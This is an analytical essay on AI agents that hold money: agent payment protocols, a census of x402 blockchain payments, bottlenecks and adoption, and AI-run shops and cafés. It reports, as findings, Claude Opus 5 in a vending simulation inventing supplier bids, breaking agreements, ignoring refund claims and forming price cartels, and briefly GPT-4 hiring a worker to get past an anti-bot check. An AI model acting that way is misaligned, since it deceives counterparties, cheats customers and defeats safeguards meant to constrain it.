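Their robotics example shows how agents might buy from each other. Robot A asks robot B, which is closer, to carry out a task and offers to pay for its time and energy. Before accepting, B pays an online agent, C, for a summary of where other robots are, to see whether the price is fair or a better job is available. The payments make sense because the machines have different owners. A warehouse operator that owned all of them could assign the task without payment, so this is another case where the need for money depends on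 whether the agents belong to the same firm.

An agent that buys from strangers can also make bad purchases. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI negotiators got better deals for their users. An agent with a weaker model could spend its budget on poor data, even if every seller were willing to serve it. x402 has no chargebacks, so the mistake would be hard to undo.

Computing power is the purchase that matters most for claims about AI speeding itself up. With more of it, an agent can try ten approaches at once instead of one after another, or run a larger model on the hardest part of a job. *The Agent Economy* proposes a market in which the owners of graphics chips, which run most AI models, list their machines and prices on a blockchain, and agents bid from their own wallets. The agents would pay from their earnings, so they would need to make a profit.

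Most agents can get more computing power without a wallet. Cloud companies already rent computers by the second to anyone with an account, and a developer can let an agent start more machines up to a limit. A wallet matters far more to an agent that no identifiable person controls, because it stops running if nobody pays its hosting bill.

One agent's gain may also come at another's expense. The supply of suitable chips this year is limited, so if agents bid for them, much of the effect will be to raise prices and move the chips to the highest bidders. This can still be useful if those bidders use the chips for something more valuable. Higher prices also encourage companies to build more data centres, but building them takes much longer than making a payment.

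### Trades too small to be worth a person's time

Suppose an employee costs the firm $30 an hour and takes four minutes to consider and make a purchase. Each purchase then costs $2 in labor on top of its price. A table of data that costs $1 and saves $2.50 worth of work isn't worth buying, because the total cost is $3. If an agent can consider and make the purchase at a cost of one cent, the firm gains $1.49 by buying the table. Once enough buyers do this, sellers have a reason to offer single tables instead of subscriptions.

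Bargaining could become cheaper in the same way. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people settle quickly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent can keep many negotiations going for months, for instance by starting in January 2026 on a rental for summer 2027. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a small payment, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Two strangers would hardly bother to arrange this themselves. (The authors have in mind a special currency for agents, so even this case doesn't strictly need dollars.)

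Each newly worthwhile trade adds less than $2, though, because the employee would already have made any purchase worth more than $2 above its price. A thousand such trades therefore add less than $2,000. The limit is higher when the employee previously had to spend an hour searching as well as four minutes paying, and in that case most of the saving comes from the agent's search. Large effects on the economy would need either an enormous number of small trades or a few that matter far more than anyone expected.

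*The Agent Economy* suggests prices of $0.001 for one use of an AI model and $0.0000001 for storing a fragment of data, and describes millions of payments a second as plausible for sophisticated systems. A million payments a second at $0.001 would cost $86.4 million a day, which would be hard to justify. At the lower price the bill would be $8,640 a day, but deciding whether to make each purchase could cost more than the purchase itself. If a model costs $3 for every million fragments of text it reads, reading 2,000 of them to judge an offer costs $0.006, six times the price of a $0.001 request. Agents would therefore have to make very cheap purchases by a standing rule instead of judging each one.

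Making something easier to produce can also make a market work less well. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers receiving so many AI-tailored job applications that the right candidate is harder to find. They expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. Cloudflare has already introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. An agent with a wallet could then read pages that others can't. If those pages used to be free, the payment only restores access the agent would have had anyway, but it would still be counted as growth in small payments.

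Some people may also prefer to keep certain transaction costs, such as the effort of going to a shop, because they enjoy them. The slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, an errand he enjoyed for the trip itself. This preference is unlikely to slow down the purchase of bicycle data, but it may well matter for shopping.

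### Hiring people

An agent will sometimes need to pay a person for something it can't buy as software. For the bicycle report, it might need photographs of the price tags in twenty shops, or a signature from a qualified accountant. It would have to find someone suitable, explain the task, agree a price, check the work and pay. GPT-4's use of a Taskrabbit worker shows why hiring people is useful to an agent and also how it can be dangerous, since the job was to get around a safeguard against bots.

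Shahidi and colleagues use the example of a broken sink. An agent can work out what is probably wrong, order the parts, choose a plumber and book a time, but the plumber still does the repair. If the owner would have spent two days phoning around and the plumber can come eight days after that, the whole process takes ten days. An agent that arranges everything instantly cuts this to eight, the same 1.25-times speedup as before. If the delay is mostly the owner's procrastination, the agent could help much more.

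Legally restricted work is harder to speed up. When the law requires an accountant or doctor to sign a document, the signer usually has to use their own judgement. An agent can prepare the papers so well that this takes ten minutes, but paying the signer to skip that judgement would defeat the purpose of the rule.

People will also want to know whom they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh observe that states register people and firms partly so that each side of a contract can take the other to court, which makes both more willing to sign. No such system exists for AI agents yet. This need not worry a worker if the market-research firm is openly the customer, since the firm can sue and be sued. A worker hired by an agent with no known owner could ask to be paid first, but would have nobody to sue if the job turned out to be dangerous or illegal.

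An agent with $500 can hire a photographer this afternoon. If a million agents try to do the same, they will compete for a limited number of photographers, and much of the money will go into higher fees. Money lets agents hire people but doesn't increase the hours people can work, so hiring is a weak basis for claiming that the whole economy will speed up.

### When another step becomes the bottleneck

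Even if payment stops causing delays, the slowest remaining step may keep the work from finishing much sooner. The best evidence comes from software, where AI has already made one stage of production much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers active a year earlier.

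The gains shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. Together, code completion, interactive agents and agents that work unattended led to about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are bundles of saved changes to a project, rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30%. The figure for releases leaves out any effect of the unattended agents, which couldn't publish releases themselves.

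Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people still have to review the code, merge it and prepare the launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple one-stage version of their model, with equal weight on AI output A and human effort H, final output is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

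The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Starting from A = H = 1, doubling the AI's output raises Y by 21%. Increasing the AI's output without limit raises Y by at most 26%, because the same people still have to do their share of the work.

The study also found a moderate overall increase in new apps on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

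The study doesn't cover payments or the software that companies build for their own use. It is observational, although two non-AI tools tested in the same way had much smaller lasting effects. Its main lesson for agents with money is that the delays it identifies come from reviewing, launching and finding users, so a wallet that removed every payment approval would leave them all in place.

An agent could use money to shorten some of these delays, for example by hiring a reviewer or buying advertisements. This is the best reply to the bottleneck objection, and it explains why, for a particular project, hiring people could matter more than faster checkout. It works less well when everyone does it, because reviewers are scarce and, if people don't spend more time on apps overall, advertising mostly moves them from one app to another.

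Bottlenecks can also ease as agents improve. Among early adopters of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after the company released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Unattended agents increased the number of pull requests (proposals to merge finished changes) by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because these agents create pull requests themselves. Letting agents handle a later stage of work can thus raise output at that stage, and payment could be such a stage in work that involves a lot of buying.

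### How quickly people and firms adapt

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think adoption will determine the pace of AI-driven change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. In slides for the paper, Narayanan separates invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then adapt to them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation), and convincing law firms to use the tool (diffusion).

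In payments, x402 and the card tokens belong to the invention stage, and ChatGPT Wallet and Mastercard's pilot to the innovation stage. Diffusion requires a company to work out which purchases an agent may make, who answers for its mistakes and what its auditors will accept. The x402 exchange takes seconds, but changing a large company's purchasing rules can take a year. So agents with money might spread slowly even if every demonstration works.

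One reply is that generative AI has spread quickly. Demirer and colleagues say the speed of its progress and diffusion distinguishes it from earlier technologies. This counts against the idea that people will take decades to try it. It is less of a problem for Narayanan's view, because he distinguishes early adoption, such as individuals building simple apps, from the later adaptation of products and habits. The weak growth in releases and app use is consistent with that distinction, but also with a delay much shorter than decades.

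Other critics accept much of the argument about diffusion. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that organisations slow things down, especially where safety is at stake. It objects to the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if it does, the change could take a long time. *Lab vs. Life*, which sets out the assumptions behind the slow forecast, says that "slow timelines ain't what they used to be". A few decades would indeed be quick for a change of that size.

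Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into single events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 moved people towards their view, since one product is weak evidence about the long run. Similarly, neither OpenAI's withdrawal of Instant Checkout nor a string of wallet launches shows whether people will eventually let agents buy things for them.

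Payment access could speed up the adoption of AI agents where the main obstacle is having to open accounts with suppliers. A two-person business may start using an agent this month if it can give the agent $20 a day instead of opening accounts with fifteen suppliers. A hospital worried about patient data and liability has much less to gain from easier payment. Adoption should therefore be fastest for cheap, low-risk purchases by small buyers, and early growth there would be a poor guide to how soon large organisations will follow.

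## How much agents are paying today

Small purchases of data and software are the easiest agent payments to count, because many of them go through x402 and leave a public record on a blockchain, which card purchases don't. Anyone can see the paying address, the receiving address and the amount. But the record doesn't show whether an AI agent made the payment, or whether one person owns both addresses.

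Ling and colleagues have made the most thorough count of x402 payments so far. They found 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They also counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, another blockchain, but their looser method there gives only an upper limit.

### How the census identified payments

Nothing on a blockchain labels a payment as x402. The agent's request and the server's 402 response never reach the ledger, which records only a USDC transfer with a signed authorisation. Other services use the same kind of authorisation for purposes unrelated to x402.

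Transfers made with a signed authorisation on Base total 140.3 million payments worth $772 million. The addresses that submitted them sent $42.3 billion in USDC transfers of all kinds. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it had a signed authorisation and was submitted by a known facilitator. They used 30 facilitators, taken from two separately maintained lists that differ on only one.

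Requiring a listed facilitator removes about 2.5% of the signed payments but 94% of their dollar value. The rule also misses real x402 payments that went through an unlisted facilitator or that a seller submitted directly.

### Whether the money leaves the group

The usual ways of spotting fake trading don't work well for agent payments. Investigators look for identical amounts, machine-like timing and many wallets funded from one source, but legitimate agents can show all of these signs. An agent may well pay $0.001 for the same service thousands of times, day and night, from a wallet that its provider tops up along with hundreds of others.

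Ling and colleagues instead asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They linked wallets that shared an unusual source of funds, or whose addresses had matching custom endings. They did not link wallets merely because the same exchange had funded them, since an exchange has many unrelated customers. They then sorted the payments on Base into three groups:

| Group | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
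|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself or another wallet in a group that no money ever leaves. Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments in November 2025. They paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

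Internal payments also stay within a linked group, but some money leaves the group. In the largest group, one funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received $415,765 in total and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

Ling and colleagues don't call internal payments fake. A company that holds its customers' wallets might use them to record real purchases, much as Stripe keeps internal accounts. But such payments aren't evidence of millions of independent customers. Fictitious and internal payments together make up 85% of the total, or 72% if groups identified only by shared funding are left out of both categories.

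People have reasons to inflate the number of payments. Public sites rank x402 services by it, and some cryptocurrency tokens are promoted by pointing to high activity. Extra payments cost almost nothing to make while facilitators cover the gas fees. The largest sustained fall in activity began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator started charging, although several large groups of wallets shut down around the same time.

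The number of payers also fell, which is not what we would expect in a growing market. It dropped from 175,234 addresses in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per address in the month rose from 23 to 920.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Removing only the fictitious payments leaves $20,258,746. Independent spending could be at most this much, if all the internal payments reflect real customers and all the unattributed ones are real purchases. At the low end, Ling and colleagues could trace $187,861 of unattributed money, about $670 a day, to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services.

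The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one because most of the difference is money sent to recipients nobody can identify. About $12.6 million of this unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue. Such an address might belong to a private data service or be the payer's own second wallet, and the two look the same on the blockchain. More blockchain data would not distinguish them, but sellers' records of what they delivered might.

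The $187,861 figure is best read as spending for which there is some positive evidence. It isn't a strict minimum, because a seller could fund a new wallet through an exchange and buy from itself, and the census might find no link. But services missing from the catalogue could make the true amount much higher.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as organic, non-organic or ambiguous, and models trained on those labels classed 88% of the unattributed payers as non-organic. This result deserves little weight, because people may mistake an honest agent's regular payments for fake ones, and the models would learn the same mistake.

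Payers in the fictitious group were active at a nearly constant rate around the clock, while typical customers of listed services had busy and quiet hours. This suggests that people's daily routines drive much of the best-documented demand, perhaps because people start their agents during the working day. But an agent that bought things by itself all night would look like the fictitious payers, so timing can't show how many such agents there are.

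The census also can't show whether a seller delivered anything, or whether the buyer would have bought it with a card.

### Why the published totals disagree

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in a 30-day period, using data collected on 3 August 2026. The payments came to $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. The paper describes this as an active market with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. It identified payments in much the same way as the census but didn't test whether buyers and sellers were linked, so its total may include a great deal of money passing back and forth between linked accounts.

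The x402 project's own figure was far higher, at $24.2 million in 30 days. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* says Bloomberg used it as a measure of what AI agents had paid. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Levine found only about $3 million for the same period in blockchain data from the analytics company Allium. A filter from another company, Artemis, reduced this to $1.6 million by removing wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Levine invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he had little reason to make the number look small.

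None of these sources explains the $24.2 million figure, but it was probably out of date. It appeared alongside a count of 75.4 million payments in 30 days. The census found 64.3 million payments on Base in November 2025, but only 25.3 million from January to late June 2026. The figure therefore fits the late 2025 peak much better than February or May 2026, and much of the activity at that peak was wallets paying themselves.

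Cumulative payments are also evidence against the figure of $24 million a month. Merit Systems' *What is x402* put all x402 payments up to 11 July 2026 at $52.1 million, but nine months at that rate would have come to $216 million.

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, reports an even larger figure in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). It counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August. The count included every payment with the right kind of signed authorisation, whether or not a known x402 facilitator handled it. About 88% of the money went through a single smart contract that moves USDC between blockchains, and Bitquery says this has nothing to do with agents.

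Bitquery looked for agents mainly by searching for very small payments. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of these. On Base, one wallet had been paying the same address about three times a second since mid-July. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others, totaling $57,115. Excluding both patterns left about 2.2 million payments a month.

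The Base wallet may also account for many of the payments counted in Jin and colleagues' study. At a steady rate, it would have made nearly five million payments by 3 August, or about 40% of the study's total.

Bitquery seems to exclude payments above about one cent. If so, the remaining 2.2 million payments were worth at most about $22,000 in total. This cutoff would exclude purchases like our $5 dataset, and possibly most of what agents spend.

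Converting the figures to 30-day amounts makes them easier to compare:

| What the figure covers | Period | Value per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery: all signed authorisations, five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| x402 project's own figure | Reported for February–March 2026 | $24.2 million |
| Ling and colleagues: all x402 payments on Base | September 2025–June 2026 | $4.7 million |
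| Levine: Allium's data | February–March 2026 | $3 million |
| Ling and colleagues: payments not shown to be fictitious | September 2025–June 2026 | $2.2 million |
| Levine: Allium's data after Artemis's filter | February–March 2026 | $1.6 million |
| Jin and colleagues: all x402 payments on Base | July–August 2026 | $0.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues: unattributed money reaching listed services | September 2025–June 2026 | $20,000 |

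The census amounts are averages over a period that included the late-2025 peak, so they overstate a typical month in 2026. Artemis's $1.6 million is within the census range, though near the top. Outsiders can't check Artemis's filter, because Artemis keeps the rules secret to stop people from evading them.

Some readings of the same data are more favourable. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and early February 2026. In another article, Four Pillars says the artificial share had dropped from about 90% early on to the 20% range, which it takes as a sign of real economic activity. But the total number of transactions also fell, so the real share could have risen without any increase in real purchases.

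The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that payments above $1 rose from about 49% of the value in early 2025 to 95% in early 2026, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Chainalysis suggested that people were moving beyond small experiments. That may be true, but payment size is weak evidence for it because more than half the value in the census was fictitious.

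### Many listings, few customers

Agents can look for sellers in Coinbase's catalogue. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings there that accepted payment on Base. These listings shared 811 recipient addresses, because a few sellers had posted thousands of near-identical entries. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234.

Of the 811 recipients, 624 had received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. The median amount received among the 624 was $3.96, which could easily come from a seller testing its own system. Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, and only 474 returned a working demand for payment.

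An agent with a wallet therefore had far fewer places to spend money than the catalogue suggested. This matters for the claim that wallets will speed agents up, because most of the time saved comes from buying from unfamiliar sellers. If our market-research firm's agent had looked for bicycle data in the catalogue, about half the websites could not have sold it anything.

Bitquery found a similar pattern in August, when the median seller on Base earned $2.50. Fewer than 6% of the sellers who received a payment in July received another in August. But about 1,300 sellers received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later. Some of those payments may have come from the sellers' own wallets, since the count doesn't check whether buyers and sellers are linked, but this group is plausibly a core of working businesses.

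Levine says most of what agents buy is for developers. Firecrawl charges $0.01 to collect data from a web page, and other companies sell browser sessions and images. Sales teams' agents also buy business contact details from a service called StableEnrich. The developer-tool companies he names also accept cards. He thinks x402 helps mainly because a buyer can try a tool once without an account or subscription.

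Levine paid $0.47 for the data in his own article. Agents can therefore be useful even if they spend little, since one might finish a valuable job after buying a few cents' worth of information.

### Cards and shopping assistants

Agents could be spending much more by card than over x402. One $400 flight booked by card costs as much as 40,000 requests for data at a cent each. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have published a total for agents' card purchases, and Visa's public dashboard, *Agentic payments*, tracks only payments over x402 and MPP.

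The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, nevertheless judged in September 2026 that agents' payments had only a small market share. Its *Agentic Payments* (2026) says that the first consumer products had reached the market but were often still in tests or pilots. The assessment covers more than blockchain payments, so it is a useful check on the x402 figures, but it predates the holiday shopping season and ChatGPT Wallet.

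The newest retail figures show rapid growth in shopping with AI, but they measure visits to retail sites rather than payments by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services were 91% higher than on Cyber Monday 2025. Adobe counts a visit when someone follows a link from an AI service to a shop. If a person asks a chatbot about running shoes, clicks on its suggestion and pays by card, the visit counts even though no agent paid.

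News coverage can blur this difference. CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026) correctly says that the 91% refers to clicks. It then immediately adds that more consumers are handing shopping tasks to AI agents, which may be true but can't be inferred from the clicks.

Visitors from AI services bought more often than other visitors. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports that the gap grew from 17% a year earlier to 72%, and that AI traffic brought in 103% more revenue per visit than other traffic. It also notes that growth in AI traffic had slowed from 670% in 2025, and that Adobe gave no figure for AI's share of visits or revenue.

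Without that share, it's impossible to calculate a dollar amount from the other percentages. Two hypothetical shares show how much the result could vary. If AI services supplied 1% of Cyber Monday visits, the 103% advantage would put their part of the $15.6 billion at about $310 million. At 5%, it would be about $1.5 billion. Neither amount would show how many of those shoppers would have bought the same things anyway.

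Quantum Metric's figures conflict with Adobe's on whether visitors from AI services buy more often. *KI-Shopping* (2026), from the German retail publication etailment, reports that Quantum Metric found purchases in 3.01% of visits from AI services, against 3.82% of all retail visits. The two companies' results could both be correct, because Quantum Metric measured the five days before Cyber Monday and Adobe measured the day itself, and they may track different shops. Quantum Metric also found that automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did. Of these findings, this one comes closest to measuring purchases by agents.

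The same article says that orders from AI channels at shops using Shopify, an online store platform, were 6.6 times as high over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025. That is fast growth in actual orders, but without the starting number, these orders could still be a tiny part of those shops' $18.1 billion in sales.

For scale, Adobe says Americans spent about $17.5 million a minute online during Cyber Monday's busiest hours. At that rate, it would take them about 70 seconds to spend as much as the census's upper limit for nine months of independent x402 payments. Most shoppers weren't buying data for a fraction of a cent, so the comparison is a better guide to the size of the two markets than to how useful x402 is to its customers.

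### Forecasts are not spending

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast $357 billion of online sales worldwide from 24 to 30 November. According to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026), it expected AI tools, including agents, to influence $75.8 billion of this, or about 21%. AI can influence a purchase by recommending a product that a person then chooses and pays for, so the $75.8 billion is not a forecast of how much agents would spend.

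Adobe's forecasts for Cyber Monday were fairly accurate. It expected $15.1 billion in sales and an 88% rise in visits from AI services, and the actual figures were $15.6 billion and 91%. This is some reason to trust Adobe's predictions about visits, but none of these forecasts was about payments made by agents.

Card networks may soon be able to provide a better number. Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies each agent, so the company could in principle count its purchases. A useful figure would separate purchases that a person approved from those an agent completed within a spending limit.

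## Whether agents can earn more than they cost to run

So far, agents have spent somebody else's money. The boldest claim about acceleration is that they could earn their own. An agent would sell something, pay for its computing from the proceeds, and use the rest to run more copies of itself, which would also earn money. It could then expand without anyone giving it a larger budget.

### Growth by reinvestment

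Let r be the revenue an agent earns per dollar of running cost, and s the share of any surplus that it reinvests. If the agent puts all its funds into running costs in each cycle, the cycle multiplies those funds by:

1 + s(r − 1)

Suppose the market-research firm gives its agent $1,000 and lets it sell bicycle reports to other companies. Each dollar it spends brings in $1.20 within a month, and it reinvests everything, so r is 1.2 and s is 1. The funds grow by 20% a month and reach about $8,900 after a year. If the firm takes half of each month's surplus, they reach only about $3,100.

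At r = 0.9, the agent loses a tenth of its funds every month. If the cheapest usable model and server cost $100 a month, the agent can no longer pay for them after 22 months.

The length of a cycle also matters, and the payment rail can shorten it. An agent whose customers pay their invoices after three months completes only four cycles a year, so at r = 1.2 it roughly doubles its money in that time. Payment over x402 would remove the wait for invoices to be paid, but not the time it takes to write a report or find a buyer.

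Growth of 20% a month would turn $1,000 into about $3.2 trillion in ten years, so r can't stay at 1.2 for long. Competition is one reason. If the agent charges $120 for a report that costs it $100 to produce, a rival can charge $115 and still make money, and the next can charge $110. A human analyst needs years of training to compete, but anyone with access to the same model can set up a similar agent in an afternoon. Price cuts should therefore push r towards 1 sooner than in most trades.

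Limited demand also limits how much an agent can gain by running more copies of itself. If 50 companies a month want a bicycle report, the agent gains nothing by running enough copies to write 60. To sell more reports, it would have to lower its price or move to a subject that people pay less for.

An agent can keep r above 1 if it has something rivals can't copy, such as exclusive data or a trusted name. Cheaper AI models raise r for a while, but rivals can use them too, so most of the saving eventually goes to customers.

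The economy can therefore gain even when agents don't, because customers pay about $100 for a report that used to cost $120. A business that reliably turned $1 into $1.20 every month would easily find investors, so its growth wouldn't depend on an agent's savings, and an r well above 1 would matter a great deal whether or not agents had wallets.

### Simulated profits

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and dishonest suppliers. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

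In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so the model made roughly 13% of that. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that its successor, Claude Opus 5, set a record of $11,182. That result apparently comes from a version of the vending test in which several models compete for customers, so it can't be fairly compared with the earlier score or the human estimate.

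Going from $500 to $11,182 in a year is a 22-fold increase, compared with 8.9 times in the example above, but the gain was only about $29 a day from selling snacks. The same agent with $50,000 to invest would not have made 100 times as much, because buying more snacks doesn't bring more people past the machine.

Some of the money also came from conduct that a real business couldn't sustain. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Futurism reported that competing agents fell into price wars in the earlier tests. This is roughly what the theory predicts. When competition pushes r towards 1, an agent told only to make money can gain by fixing prices with its rivals, and then gain again by undercutting them.

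Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but made less money. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in the earlier models. A single model is weak evidence that honesty reduces an agent's earnings, since Opus 4.8 may have been worse at the job for other reasons. Still, a law-abiding agent would probably earn less than the record scores suggest.

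A simulated balance can't pay a real computing bill. The simulation's designers decide how many customers arrive, what they will pay and what the agent is charged for. The scores are useful for comparing models, and they suggest that newer ones are generally better at staying organised over a long job, but they don't measure r for a real business.

### The office shop that learned to make a profit

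Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the test into a real office. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs supplied the goods and restocked the shop.

Claudius lost money through obvious mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free. It gave employees a 25% discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid.

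The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weekly losses largely disappeared as the project went on and the shop expanded to New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it had customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Another addition, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, probably did more harm than good. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

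Claudius could not pay for anything in the second phase, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. The shop still became profitable, because of better models, better information and stricter procedures. A shop that restocks a few times a week can wait an hour for approval, so the result is weaker evidence about businesses that buy constantly.

The profit also doesn't account for much of the help Claudius received. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when Claudius got into trouble with customers. For example, someone had to tell it that a deal it was about to make for onions at a fixed future price would break a 1958 American law. Anthropic doesn't put a price on its staff's time or say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models.

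It also helped that Anthropic's employees began to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, though largely because they had moved on to other tricks. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a similar kiosk, they talked it into giving away its stock. Futurism reports that the kiosk started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

### A store in San Francisco

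Andon Labs next tried a full-size shop, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says that Luna chose the merchandise, posted job advertisements and interviewed about 20 people. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It employs the shop's workers itself and guarantees their pay.

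Luna forecast that it would be profitable within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its models.

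These figures give very different values of r depending on which costs we count. Fortune (2026) says that Luna hired two full-time workers. Their wages aren't public, so the last row of the table assumes $20 an hour for each of them:

| Costs counted over five months | Total cost | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | $20,000 | 1.00 |
| AI models and rent | $57,500 | 0.35 |
| AI models, rent and wages | about $92,000 | about 0.22 |

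None of these totals includes the cost of the goods on the shelves, so the true r is even lower. Even the first row's r may be too high. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate, who wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the AI.

The loss was also larger than the fall in the budget. Even if all the revenue went back into the budget, Luna could have spent at most about $60,000 from it. That is less than the estimated combined cost of the models, rent and wages, so Andon Labs probably paid for some of these separately.

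Some of the causes are common in badly run shops. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and he had to order a soda from Luna by telephone because the clerk in front of him wasn't allowed to sell it.

Luna also needed more human help with management than "AI-run" suggests. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". According to News Anyway, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. etailment adds that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law.

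A new shop often loses money in its first months, whoever runs it, and Andon Labs didn't open a second one under a human manager for comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the loss was due to Luna, but a credit card and a large budget weren't enough to prevent it.

### A café in Stockholm

The company's Stockholm café has done no better. An agent called Mona manages the staff and stock there, while human baristas make the coffee. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink since mid-April. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so there was reason then to hope that the accounts would improve.

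Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, revenue was no more than the cost of running Mona's model (r ≤ 1), which left nothing to pay for coffee beans, rent or a barista.

Mona probably made things worse by deciding to stop ordering fresh food. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, says that Mona did this after noticing unsold pastries going to waste in the summer. The only thing left to eat was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste went down, but lunchtime customers saw the empty display and left. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona from Google's Gemini to a newer OpenAI model, so a better model didn't prevent the mistake, or at least didn't correct it.

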